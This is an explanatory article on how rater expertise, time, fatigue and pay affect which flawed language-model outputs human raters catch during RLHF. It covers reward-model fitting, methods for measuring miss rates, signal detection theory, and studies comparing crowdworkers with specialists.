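# How rater expertise, time limits, fatigue and pay affect which flawed AI outputs are caught

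## Human ratings and how a missed error is rewarded

Human rating is the practice of paying people, called raters, to judge a language model's outputs by scoring them, comparing them or marking them right or wrong. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. Developers use the ratings to train a model towards answers that people approve of and to test whether a new version is better than the last.

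Ratings enter training mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that raters would approve. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that developers use the method for goals they cannot write down as a formula, and that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. But the method depends on raters telling the two apart. When a rater approves an answer that contains a mistake, the training procedure cannot separate the mistake from whatever the rater liked.

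### One flawed answer, from prompt to training

Suppose a user asks how much they will owe after two years on a $1,000 loan at 5% a year, compounded annually, with no repayments. The correct figure is $1,102.50, because the second year's interest is charged on $1,050. The model, already partly trained to answer questions, produces two answers. Answer A explains compound interest in friendly, tidy steps, but adds $50 twice and arrives at $1,100. Answer B gives only the correct figure. The rater, who has many more items to get through, finds A clearer and picks it. The developer records the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer.

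The developer uses many such records to fit a reward model, a second model that predicts raters' judgments and stands in for them during training. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In the standard version, which Lambert derives from the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, the difference between two scores gives the probability that a rater prefers one answer to the other. If A has score a and B has score b, then

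P(rater prefers A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Fitting adjusts the reward model to minimize the average loss, −ln P(chosen answer preferred), which makes the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Suppose the reward model initially scores A at 0.2 and B at 0.8. The rater's choice, A, then has a probability of about 0.35, and the loss is 1.04. If fitting moves the scores until A leads by 1, the probability rises to 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the two scores and which answer the rater chose, so it has no term for the $1,102.50.

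A few careless choices only weaken a reward model's preference for the right answer, but a mistake that most raters make reverses it. Suppose raters compare a polished wrong answer with a plain right one 100 times, and the model can set the score gap (wrong minus right) to whatever best fits their choices. If they pick the wrong answer 30 times, the gap is ln(30/70), or about −0.85, and the right answer still scores higher. If they pick it 70 times, the gap is about +0.85 and the wrong answer scores higher. In practice, a reward model also applies what it learned from other prompts. If raters favour long or neatly formatted answers there, the polished answer may gain from that even where they check the sums.

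In the last step, the developer gives the language model a fresh set of prompts. The model writes several answers to each, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The cycle then repeats. Raters don't have to read any of these answers, so a choice one of them made about a loan can affect what the model later writes about mortgages or savings accounts. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, because the score is only a proxy for what they want, but the penalty does not correct scores that are higher for the wrong sum.

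Some developers leave out the reward model. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points to direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model on the chosen and rejected answers. If a rater misses an error and chooses the flawed answer, this method trains the language model directly on that choice.

### Correct, approved, predicted

Correctness, rater approval and predicted approval are three different things. Answer A is incorrect even though a rater approved it. The reward model's score predicts rater approval, and the developer can compute it for any answer, including one that no person has seen.

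A reward model's score, raters' approval and an answer's correctness can differ for two reasons. A rater may approve a wrong answer after overlooking the faulty sum, or the reward model may predict approval badly, for instance by giving a high score to an answer that every rater would have rejected. More comparisons of the same quality can improve the model's predictions, but they don't fix the overlooked sum, because a model that perfectly predicted raters who overlook it would also favour Answer A.

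A wrong answer can also win even if the rater misses no errors. Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct. If both answers get the interest wrong, a rater who spots both mistakes must choose the less bad answer or, if the form allows it, call a tie.

Not every output has a correct version. Lambert compares two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question with no answer to look up. Coyne separates three roles that raters may play: extending the designers' own preferences to new cases, giving evidence about facts, or deciding with some authority on behalf of the public. The idea of a missed error applies mainly to the second role, where there is a fact or an agreed standard for the rater to get wrong. Organisers score raters against gold labels, which are verdicts treated as true and may come from a test, a known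 answer or slow expert review. If the designers write the gold labels from their own opinions, a high score shows that raters agree with the designers, who may have missed the same mistake.

With gold labels in hand, an organiser can count two kinds of failure. The miss rate is the share of flawed outputs that raters approve (some papers call it the human false positive rate). The false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that they reject. Take a rater who judges 200 answers, of which 50 are flawed:

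| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Sound answers | 135 | 15 | 150 |

The miss rate is 15 out of 50, or 30%, and the false alarm rate is 15 out of 150, or 10%. The rater's verdict matches the gold label on 170 of the 200 answers, an accuracy of 85%. A rater who approved everything unread would still be 75% accurate, with a miss rate of 100%. Rejecting everything would reduce the miss rate to zero but make the ratings just as useless, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

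The share of approved answers that are flawed depends on the mix of answers the rater receives as well as on the rater's skill. In this example, 15 of the 150 approved answers are flawed, or 10%. If the same rater judged 200 answers from a better model, only 10 of them flawed, and approved flawed and sound answers at the same rates as before, 3 of the 174 approved answers would be flawed, or under 2%. When a rater compares one sound answer with one flawed one, a miss means choosing the flawed one, and a rater who chooses at random will miss half the time.

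### Who the raters are and what they do

A crowdworker is a rater from an open online pool who has given no proof of knowing the subject being rated. A trained generalist has been instructed and screened for the rating task but has no particular background in the subject. A specialist has verified training or work experience in it. Whether a rater is a specialist therefore depends on the subject, so a tax lawyer who rates answers about drug doses counts as a generalist.

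Screening does not always test subject knowledge. Coyne contrasts two projects from 2022. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI compared candidates' judgments with those of its researchers and used 75% agreement as a soft cut-off. Anthropic chose its crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by agreement. Neither method would show whether a rater can calculate compound interest.

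The workforce has since moved towards people with professional backgrounds. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes its better-qualified members as a mix of professionals facing layoffs, underemployed writers, full-time employees with a side job and recent holders of advanced degrees. Mercor, which supplies such workers to AI developers, says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese feature whose title means "Their new job is teaching AI to replace them". One of them, a former journalist and content marketer whom the feature calls Katya, first joined several hundred people who wrote sample prompts, ideal answers and long lists of criteria for an ideal answer. Each task took several hours. After the client cancelled that project, she judged chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions.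 Many of the conversations were apparently with people in Malaysia and Vietnam who were practising their English.

Her two jobs cover much of what organisers ask raters to do. Most often, they ask raters to compare two outputs, as in the loan example. Raters often answer on a scale from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", though some developers use an even number of points to prevent ties. Developers commonly reduce these answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before they fit the reward model, so a hesitant choice then counts as much as a certain one.

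A score, say from 1 to 5, rates a single answer and mixes correctness with clarity and usefulness, so a 3 may mean a correct but dull answer or a lively one with a small error. A right-or-wrong verdict covers only correctness. Organisers can ask for a verdict on the whole answer or on each step of the reasoning. If they ask for each step, the rater has to look at the line where $50 appears for the second time. Listing errors requires more of raters, because they must say what is wrong and where.

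A grading rubric breaks the judgment into written criteria, often weighted, which a person or another model checks one by one. The errors it catches depend on which ones its author anticipated. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request that a museum curator suggest five obscure ancient artefacts for an exhibition. Its five hard rules require the answer to list exactly five items, draw them from different cultures and periods, describe their significance and mysterious origins, and convey a sense of intrigue. None requires that the artefacts exist, and accuracy appears only under a softer principle about communicating clearly.

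### Where people still rate in 2026

Much of this work no longer needs a person. A computer can run a program against tests or compare a mathematical answer with a known result, and developers now do a large share of their reinforcement learning on such tasks. For other tasks, a second language model can judge the output. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human comparison costs about $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, while a model's judgment costs less than one cent.

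People are still used where those substitutes fall short. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes RLHF and its AI-feedback variant as still the predominant way to train models on tasks whose answers no program can check. Lambert finds that model-written examples have largely replaced human-written ones, but that leading companies still treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. In testing, model judges do much of the scoring, while people create the benchmarks and establish the correct answers. Some developers send most items to a model judge and only the difficult ones to people. This saves money, but it also means that human raters see the items on which errors are hardest to notice.

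Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that hundreds of contractors on one OpenAI project read real ChatGPT conversations and rate and criticise the replies, looking for faults such as excessive flattery. An internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors, some of whom review the others' work. OpenAI's contractors may not use AI for any of this work, but several have lost their jobs for doing so. Some ratings sold as human were therefore partly produced by a model.

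Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while a model's are consistent but biased. This only partly justifies keeping people in the process. Noise averages out over many ratings, as the 30 wrong choices in 100 did. But an error that most raters overlook is a bias, and more ratings from the same people under the same conditions will reproduce it.

### What an organiser can change

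The person who arranges the rating often works through a vendor. Lambert describes a typical small contract, worth around $500,000, in which data arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks and the buyer discards much of the early material. Instructions, quality checks and the method of combining several raters' verdicts must all be settled. The person arranging the rating can also choose, directly or through the contract, who rates, for how long, in what sessions and for what pay.

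Expertise, time limits, fatigue and pay could each determine whether a rater catches the error in Answer A. Someone who has worked with loans may see immediately that $1,100 is simple interest. Other raters could still find the mistake by redoing the sum, if their time budget (the minutes they are allowed or paid for on one item) is long enough. The same person may redo the sum on the tenth item of the morning and skip it on the hundredth. Under a piece rate, a fixed payment per item however long it takes, stopping to check a sum lowers a rater's hourly earnings.

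## Measuring what raters miss

In ordinary rating records, a missed error looks the same as a correct approval. To count misses, an organiser needs to know the flaws in some items independently of the raters' verdicts. This can be done by planting errors in outputs, determining the correct verdicts on existing outputs in advance, or slowly reviewing a sample after the raters have finished with it.

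### Sorting errors by what it takes to catch them

Missed errors are easier to act on when they are grouped by the minimum a careful rater needs to notice them, and counted within each group. A single overall miss rate is not much help with staffing, because it averages over errors that call for different remedies.

| Kind of error | What the rater needs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible error | Careful reading of the prompt and the answer | An answer recommends a product and later warns against it |
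| Checkable error | A source, a calculation or a test run | An answer cites page 13 of a ten-page paper |
| Knowledge error | Background in the subject, without which the rater would not know what to check | An answer about helicopter noise expands "BVI" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" |

The sum in the loan example is a checkable error for most people, though a banker might see it at once.

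The last two examples in the table come from *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026). In the same work, ten scientists judged a model's answers about papers they had written. Without prompting, all ten noticed places where the model had misread their work, but only one noticed invented citation details, even though the scientists were experts in the subject and the details could be checked. At least five others found some when a list of specific questions prompted them to look.

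A small pretest in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026) points to the opposite gap. A programmer and two clinical psychologists read a software specification with three planted flaws. All three noticed the ethical problem, but only the programmer noticed the database security hole. Three readers are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

Visible errors can still be hard to catch. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) describes evaluators who skimmed fluent answers, filled in the gaps themselves and had trouble noticing contradictions. Omissions are hard to classify as visible or not. If the prompt asked for five items and the answer has four, the gap is visible. But when an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction, nothing on the page shows the omission, so only someone who knows the interaction should be there will notice.

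### Seeding known errors

A seeded error is a known flaw that the organiser places in an output to see whether raters find it. A workable procedure is:

1. Take outputs from the model that the raters will judge, and have specialists confirm that they are sound.
2. Insert an error of a chosen kind and severity, and write down where it is and why it is wrong.
3. Keep a clean copy of each output to measure false alarms, and never show one rater both copies.
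4. Have a second person confirm that the error is real and makes the answer worse.
5. Mix the items into ordinary work, with the usual pay and time budget.
6. Ask raters for a reason, and record whether it names the planted error.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tests AI reviewers on scientific papers, and its design is worth copying. Each paper appears in three flawed versions and one clean version, which is easy to forget to include. Each flawed version contains four errors, one of each type, and across the three versions every type appears at three levels of severity. Spreading the twelve errors over three versions keeps any one version from being implausibly bad.

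Step 4 matters because many inserted errors turn out not to be errors. In *FLAWS* (2025), human checkers accepted 53 of 59 errors that one model had inserted into scientific papers, and 57 of 59 from another. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists checked errors that GPT-4 had written into radiology reports. Left-right swaps came out as intended in 95% of cases, but negation errors in only 63%. *Tampered ML* (2026) uses a good two-stage check. A reviewer first sees the original and altered research designs side by side and picks the sounder one, and only then learns what the flaw was and judges whether it was fair.

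An answer can also contain a real error and still be no worse overall than the alternative. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, found test pairs in which the "correct" answer was artificially short and the answer with the inserted flaw was detailed. A rater who picks the detailed answer may have seen the flaw and reasonably judged the short answer less useful.

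The last step is to check whether raters rejected a flawed answer because they found the flaw or for some other reason. A rater who rejects the loan answer for being chatty has not found the wrong sum. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) calls a rejection that names the actual fault a "right-reason hit" and counts it separately.

The bigger difficulty is that planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than the ones a model makes by itself. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers to test AI reviewers. The first batch was too easy to be a useful test, so Litvak began deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. In the final version, the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. A set made only of wrong statements would therefore have made the same reviewers look better.

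By contrast, OpenAI's *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that planted bugs were more severe and harder for people to catch than a comparison set of natural ones. Contractors inserted the bugs into model-written code and tried to confirm that an AI critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. However, the natural set consisted of bugs that a rater had already caught once, so it could not include any that raters always miss. The result therefore doesn't show how the planted bugs compare with natural errors as a whole.

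For that reason, a miss rate on seeded errors is a poor estimate of the miss rate on ordinary work. It works much better for comparing two groups of raters, or two time limits, on the same items, though the result still covers only the kinds of error in the set. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) altered some of an AI judge's scores for teaching videos and asked twelve people with teaching experience to check the scores. The raters caught 44% of the 26 valid alterations, with a 10% false alarm rate. They caught 29% when the score was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. The researchers had screened out any alteration that took outside subject knowledge to detect, so the study doesn't measure how often raters catch knowledge errors.

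### Using items with gold labels

Gold-labelled items are usually real model outputs, so artificial errors are not a concern, but labelling them is slow. Fourteen academics and graduate students labelled model answers for *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024), with one person judging each case and another verifying it. The work took about 90 hours, or six minutes a case. Programs with good tests and arithmetic problems with known answers are quicker to label, but they over-represent errors that a computer could have caught without a rater.

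Wrong gold labels make good raters look worse than they are. If 5 of 50 answers labelled "flawed" are in fact sound, a perfect rater approves all five and appears to have a miss rate of 10%. The reverse error, labelling a flawed answer "sound", is more troublesome because raters who overlook the same flaw as the label's author get credit for a correct approval.

Published audits don't give a single rate for wrong labels, mostly because auditors look where they expect errors. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined 998 cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models tested chose the same "wrong" answer. An automated verifier found the gold label wrong in 238 of them (24%) and right in 653. That 24% applies only to these suspicious questions. Land and Bikel flagged items on which stronger models were more likely to reject the official answer. An AI adjudicator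 classed 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or a matter of taste, against 3% of the rest. An organiser can similarly recheck any gold label that the best raters keep contradicting.

The verdict on a label also depends on who audits it. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) looked for errors in the test portion of HH-RLHF, a public collection of human choices between model answers. One AI arbiter confirmed 191 wrong labels, at least two of three arbiters agreed on 118, and all three agreed on only 38. The arbiters differed mainly in how strict they were about calling a label wrong.

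Some labels measure something other than what raters were asked to judge. A common shortcut labels an answer false if it doesn't follow from a stored reference answer. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) shows that strict versions of this rule err mostly by labeling factually correct answers false. Raters who judged truth would then seem to miss errors when they rightly accepted those answers.

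### Having specialists re-review a sample

In re-review, the organiser gives specialists a random sample of outputs that have already been rated, hides the first verdicts, and allows enough time to look things up. This is the only one of the methods that can reveal kinds of error the organiser had not thought of, because it does not rely on planted errors.

Measuring what raters miss requires a sample that includes outputs they approved. In *LLMs as Span Annotators*, Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) rechecked 108 error marks made by crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test. The researchers judged only 45% of the marks correct, which suggests that many were false alarms, but rechecking marks can't show which errors the crowdworkers missed. In *Thinking Like a Botanist* (2026), by contrast, a fourth expert, unaware of the earlier flags, checked 500 plant images that nobody had flagged.

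A second rater from the same pool, working in the same way, will tend to miss the same things as the first. McAleese and colleagues report that when one contractor had rated an answer "flawless", a second contractor working unaided rated it poorly only 6% of the time. Contractors given an AI critique found a substantial problem in 24% of cases, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which the critique had already pointed to a problem. Still, the 6% is best read as a low estimate of how many "flawless" answers contain errors.

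*Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* reports a more thorough version from medical journals. Two systematic reviewers assessed 119 real manuscripts on nine points of reporting. Against their assessments, the journals' usual peer review classified an average of 5.03 points correctly, while early-career researchers with a checklist tool classified 6.39. Unlike seeding, this method compares reviewers on naturally occurring flaws. However, the score counts both missed flaws and false alarms as errors, so the checklist users may have been better at spotting flaws, better at judging how strict to be, or both.

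Specialists also miss errors, so their re-review gives only a lower bound on the number of errors the original raters missed. The bound is loosest for errors outside the specialists' training.

### Strict raters and discerning raters

A rater can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them or simply by rejecting more. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two. It supposes that every answer arouses some amount of suspicion in the rater. Flawed answers arouse more on average, but the ranges overlap, and the rater rejects whatever passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in units of their spread. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

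d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −(z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)) / 2

The hit rate is the share of flawed outputs that the rater rejects, or one minus the miss rate. The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

A rater who rejects 80% of flawed outputs (hits) and 10% of good ones (false alarms) has a d′ of about 2.1, because z(0.80) is 0.84, z(0.10) is −1.28, and d′ is the difference between them. Someone who guesses has a d′ of zero. The rater's c is about 0.22. A positive c means the rater is lenient, rejecting an output only when their suspicion is above the midpoint between the average levels for good and flawed outputs, and a negative c means the rater is strict.

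| | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Rater 2 | 90% | 20% | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Rater 3 | 90% | 40% | 1.53 | −0.51 |

Rater 2 misses half as many errors as Rater 1 but is no better at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Rater 1 could match Rater 2's figures by rejecting more of the doubtful cases. Rater 3 also catches more errors than Rater 1 but is worse at telling flawed answers from sound ones. Ranking the three by errors caught would still put Rater 1 last.

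An attempt to raise the catch rate may make raters quicker to object without making them better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that in experiments with people, changing the rewards moves the criterion but not the ability to discriminate. The catch rate in Dong and colleagues' study also depends on both. Their pooled catch rate of 44% and false-alarm rate of 10% give a d′ (discrimination) of about 1.1 and a c (criterion) of about 0.7, which is very lenient. Equally discerning raters with a neutral criterion would have caught about 71%, with 29% false alarms. This estimate is rough because it pools twelve people, but it suggests that reluctance to object accounted for a good part of the misses.

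The formulas assume that suspicion has the same spread for flawed and sound answers, and they fail at rates of 0% or 100%, where z is infinite. The usual fix is to add half an item to the count and one to the total, so that 20 hits out of 20 become 20.5 out of 21. *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems* (2020) applies the theory to human labelling but cautions that it neglects several problems of conceptual judgement. For example, a crowdworker may not find a knowledge error suspicious at all. A stricter threshold would then reject more sound answers and catch the error only by accident. It is therefore worth calculating the hit rate and d′ separately for each kind of error.

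### How many errors get through, and how sure one can be

Suppose 1,000 answers include 200 flawed ones, and the raters have a miss rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 10%. They approve 80 of the flawed answers and 720 of the 800 sound ones, so 10% of the 800 approved answers are flawed.

That share depends on the proportion of answers that are flawed. With the same raters and a test batch in which half the answers were flawed, it would have been about 31%. The miss and false alarm rates carry over from a test to ordinary work much better than that share does, provided raters stay as alert when errors are rare.

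These raters have the same d′ as Rater 3. With Rater 3's stricter threshold, they would approve only 20 flawed answers among 500, or 4%, but would reject 320 sound answers instead of 80. Whether the stricter threshold is worth using depends on how hard it is to replace a sound answer.

In a re-review, specialists check answers that raters have already judged. Suppose raters approved 800 answers and rejected 200. If specialists find 10 flawed answers in a random 100 of the approved ones, the organiser can estimate that raters missed 80 in all. To calculate the miss rate, the specialists must also check the 200 rejected answers. If 120 of those are flawed, the estimated total is 200 flawed answers, of which raters missed 80, or 40%.

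All of these figures have sampling error, which is larger in smaller tests. If raters catch 60 of 100 seeded errors, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 100), or about 4.9 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 50% to 70%. If the 100 are split evenly among the three kinds of error, the interval for each kind widens to about 17 points either way. Two groups of raters tested on separate sets of 100 would have to differ by around 14 points before the gap clearly exceeded chance. Narrowing the interval for a single catch rate to 5 points either way takes about 370 seeded errors.

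Adding raters does not fully make up for having few errors for them to judge. Dong and colleagues collected 312 verdicts on altered scores, but these came from twelve people judging the same 26 alterations in twelve videos. They calculated their main intervals by resampling whole videos, which accounts for the relationship between verdicts on the same video.

### Why agreement between raters is not detection

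Most projects measure inter-rater agreement, which is how often two raters give the same verdict on the same item, rather than what raters miss. Measuring agreement needs no gold labels and costs little. It is a fair test of whether raters apply the instructions consistently, but it does not show that they find errors.

Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, 20 of them flawed. Both reject the same 8 flawed answers and approve everything else, so they agree on every item but miss 60% of the flawed answers. In a second pair, each rater catches 80% of the flawed answers and wrongly rejects 10% of the sound ones, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on only about 79% of items, but each catches twice as many flawed answers as either rater in the first pair, and together they catch 96% on average.

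Correcting for chance agreement does not help. Cohen's kappa, the most common correction, is (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ), where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected if the raters gave their verdicts independently at their usual rates. The first pair has a perfect kappa of 1, and the second has a kappa of 0.43.

Such shared blind spots do occur. One video in Dong and colleagues' study placed DNA replication in the wrong stage of cell division. The AI judge caught the mistake, but all twelve raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct, including one who said they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

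Raters may also agree because they misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) warn in *Data Annotation as Measurement*. Their paper draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, adds that similar experts may agree closely while amplifying a shared bias, and that low agreement sometimes reflects a question with more than one defensible answer.

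Disagreement is still a good way to find unclear instructions and items that deserve another look. But if an organiser sends only disputed items to the specialists, they never see errors that nobody disputed, such as the cell-division error. Every re-review sample therefore has to include some answers that all the raters approved.

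## Choosing between crowdworkers and specialists

A biologist would probably have caught the cell-division error that twelve people with teaching experience all accepted. Whether a specialist is worth paying for depends on how many of the important errors are knowledge errors, since an attentive crowdworker can catch visible errors and, given time, many checkable ones. Studies that gave crowdworkers and specialists the same material mostly support this. They also suggest that some of the crowdworkers' poor results come from inattention, and that self-described specialists often perform no better than anyone else. None of the recent studies reports a miss rate for both groups, so the size of the gap can only be inferred from agreement, accuracy and false alarms.

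### Dismissive replies, hotel summaries and pronouns

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, collected ratings from three experts and a larger group of crowdworkers on 200 conversations in which one party describes a personal problem and the other offers support. The raters answered 21 questions, such as how far the supporter validated or dismissed the other party's emotions, drawn from four rating schemes. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

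The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which treats a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5. Median agreement was 0.58 between two experts and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts (the paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table of results supports the higher figure). The gap varied a lot by question. On whether a reply was relevant, the crowd agreed with the experts (0.56) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.44 to 0.58). On whether it dismissed the person's emotions, agreement was only 0.12 between the crowd and the experts, compared with 0.35 to 0.51 among the experts. Anyone who reads the conversation can see whether a reply is relevant, but a rater may need to know why a friendly phrase can be unhelpful to recognise that it is dismissive.

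One supporter wrote that "we all wish things were different". The experts marked this as dismissive because it treats the person's trouble as something everybody has. One crowdworker agreed, one saw validation, one saw understanding and one saw encouragement to say more. This example comes from a set of 50 conversations. In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, while no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

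That 48% makes individual crowdworkers look worse than they were. Each conversation typically had three crowdworkers, and if they erred independently, an error rate of about 20% each would produce that figure. The comparison also favours the experts, because a reply counted as dismissive when the median expert said so, meaning at least two of the three agreed.

Training did little to close the gap. The crowdworkers had an hour of training for one of the four sets of conversations and still fell short of the experts, even on whether a reply asked about the other person's experiences. But it isn't obvious that organisers should always prefer the experts' ratings. Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people seeking support on nine questions, and on six of them the crowd was closer to those ratings than the experts were. The researchers suspect that the crowd and the support seekers were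 both being generous. An organiser who wants replies that people like could still reasonably prefer the crowd's ratings, but one who wants replies that meet a clinical or communication standard should not.

When crowdworkers checked summaries, their main fault was raising false alarms. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short AI-written hotel descriptions by comparing them with the hotels' own longer descriptions. As attention checks, each person also received two items with a conspicuous planted error, such as a view across the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai. Only 24% passed these checks, although the researchers had run three pilots, recruited people with approval rates above 90% and offered a bonus for passing.

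Specialists at the hotel-search company trivago then examined 60 of the passages that crowdworkers had marked as wrong, and found no error in 32. These false alarms were more common with longer hotel descriptions. Schmidtová and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers who couldn't quickly find a fact in the source assumed that the model had made it up. Since the specialists looked only at marked passages, the study provides little evidence about what the crowd missed. The 24% doesn't measure missing expertise either, because noticing the Hudson in Dubai takes no knowledge of the hotel trade. More attentive people or shorter source texts might have helped as much as specialists.

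In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked 73 people to decide whether "they" in a Reddit comment referred to several people, to anyone of a certain kind or to one specific person. Crowdworkers who had declared skills in "English language" on the recruitment platform Prolific were right 68.5% of the time, about the same as those who had not (69.0%). Seven students whom Hartmann recruited locally for their strong results in linguistics classes were right 80.8% of the time, even though all of them spoke English as a second language.

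Seven students are too few to settle the matter, and their lead over the crowdworkers was not statistically significant (p = 0.104). Two of the students had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped. The tie between the two crowd groups is harder to attribute to small samples, since they had 41 and 25 people. Hartmann attributes it to the platform's category being too vague to identify people who had studied linguistics. The task was also to label human writing, so it tested subject knowledge without the added difficulty of judging a fluent wrong answer.

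A specialist's field also matters. Martin-Boyle and colleagues had two scientists and a developer of language models comment on 68 model answers about the scientists' own papers. Of the 49 kinds of comment, 20 came from both the scientists and the developer, 15 only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. In one answer about testing a microphone array, the scientist saw that the model had confused the order of the tests, while the developer noted only that the answer lacked detail and left out crucial information. An AI specialist is therefore useful as a second reader alongside a subject specialist, but a poor replacement for one.

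### Earlier comparisons, and a crowd that matched professionals

Researchers found similar results with older, weaker models. In *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of leading machine translation systems, with the whole document in view. The translators' ranking differed substantially from the crowdworkers' ranking, and the translators clearly preferred human translations to machine ones. The main comparison changed the rating method as well as the raters, so expertise does not explain all of the difference.

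*The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation* (Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer, 2021) compared crowdworkers with English teachers. The teachers rated human-written stories above model-written ones, but the crowdworkers did not tell them apart, even after strict screening. The crowdworkers did better when they saw a human text and a model text together, an inexpensive change that an organiser can try before hiring specialists.

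Two other well-known papers from this period often appear alongside these, but neither compares crowdworkers with specialists. Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, found that untrained people identified text by GPT-3, a 2020 model, no better than chance, and that brief training raised accuracy to 55% at most. They had no specialist group. Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired specialists in seven fields to choose between long answers and explain their choices. The explanations show that specialists care about completeness, which is hard for an outsider to judge, but the study doesn't measure how often an outsider would have judged wrongly.

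Crowds sometimes match professionals. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) compared the two on 207 news articles that Facebook's algorithms had flagged for checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article, while 1,128 crowdworkers rated articles from the headline and opening sentence alone. The average rating of a small, politically balanced group of crowdworkers agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as the fact-checkers agreed with one another.

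Several things favoured the crowd here. Many people know enough about current events to tell when a headline is implausible. Averaging their ratings partly cancelled out individual mistakes, and balancing the groups politically removed one obvious source of shared error. The professionals also did not fully agree with each other, which lowered the standard the crowd had to meet. A crowd would probably do much worse at rating answers about drug interactions, because most of its members would know too little for averaging to help.

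### When half an hour and a search engine are not enough

Extra time lets non-specialists look things up, but the best-known evidence suggests that it doesn't replace expertise. *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023) describes a set of very hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The question writers held doctorates in those subjects or were working towards them. Other specialists in the same field then answered each question, as did highly skilled people from other fields. These non-experts could search the web freely but not ask an AI assistant, and they spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

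The specialists were right 65% of the time and the non-experts 34%. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%. If people either know the answer or guess at random, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the non-experts about 12%. Excluding clear mistakes that the specialists recognised afterwards raises their score to 74%.

The researchers paid question writers more for questions that other specialists could answer and outsiders could not, so the large gap in these figures was partly intended and does not represent typical questions. GPQA does show that a number of such questions exist, and that half an hour of searching helps outsiders very little with them. Many outsiders probably couldn't tell which of the pages they found were relevant. Programmers have a milder form of this problem when they review code that uses a library they don't know.

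GPQA also tests whether people can answer questions, which is different from spotting errors. A rater judging a model's answer can see its reasoning, and may find an algebra mistake or an invented reference without being able to solve the problem. But the rater may also be misled by a confident, well-written argument for a wrong answer, which people answering GPQA questions don't see.

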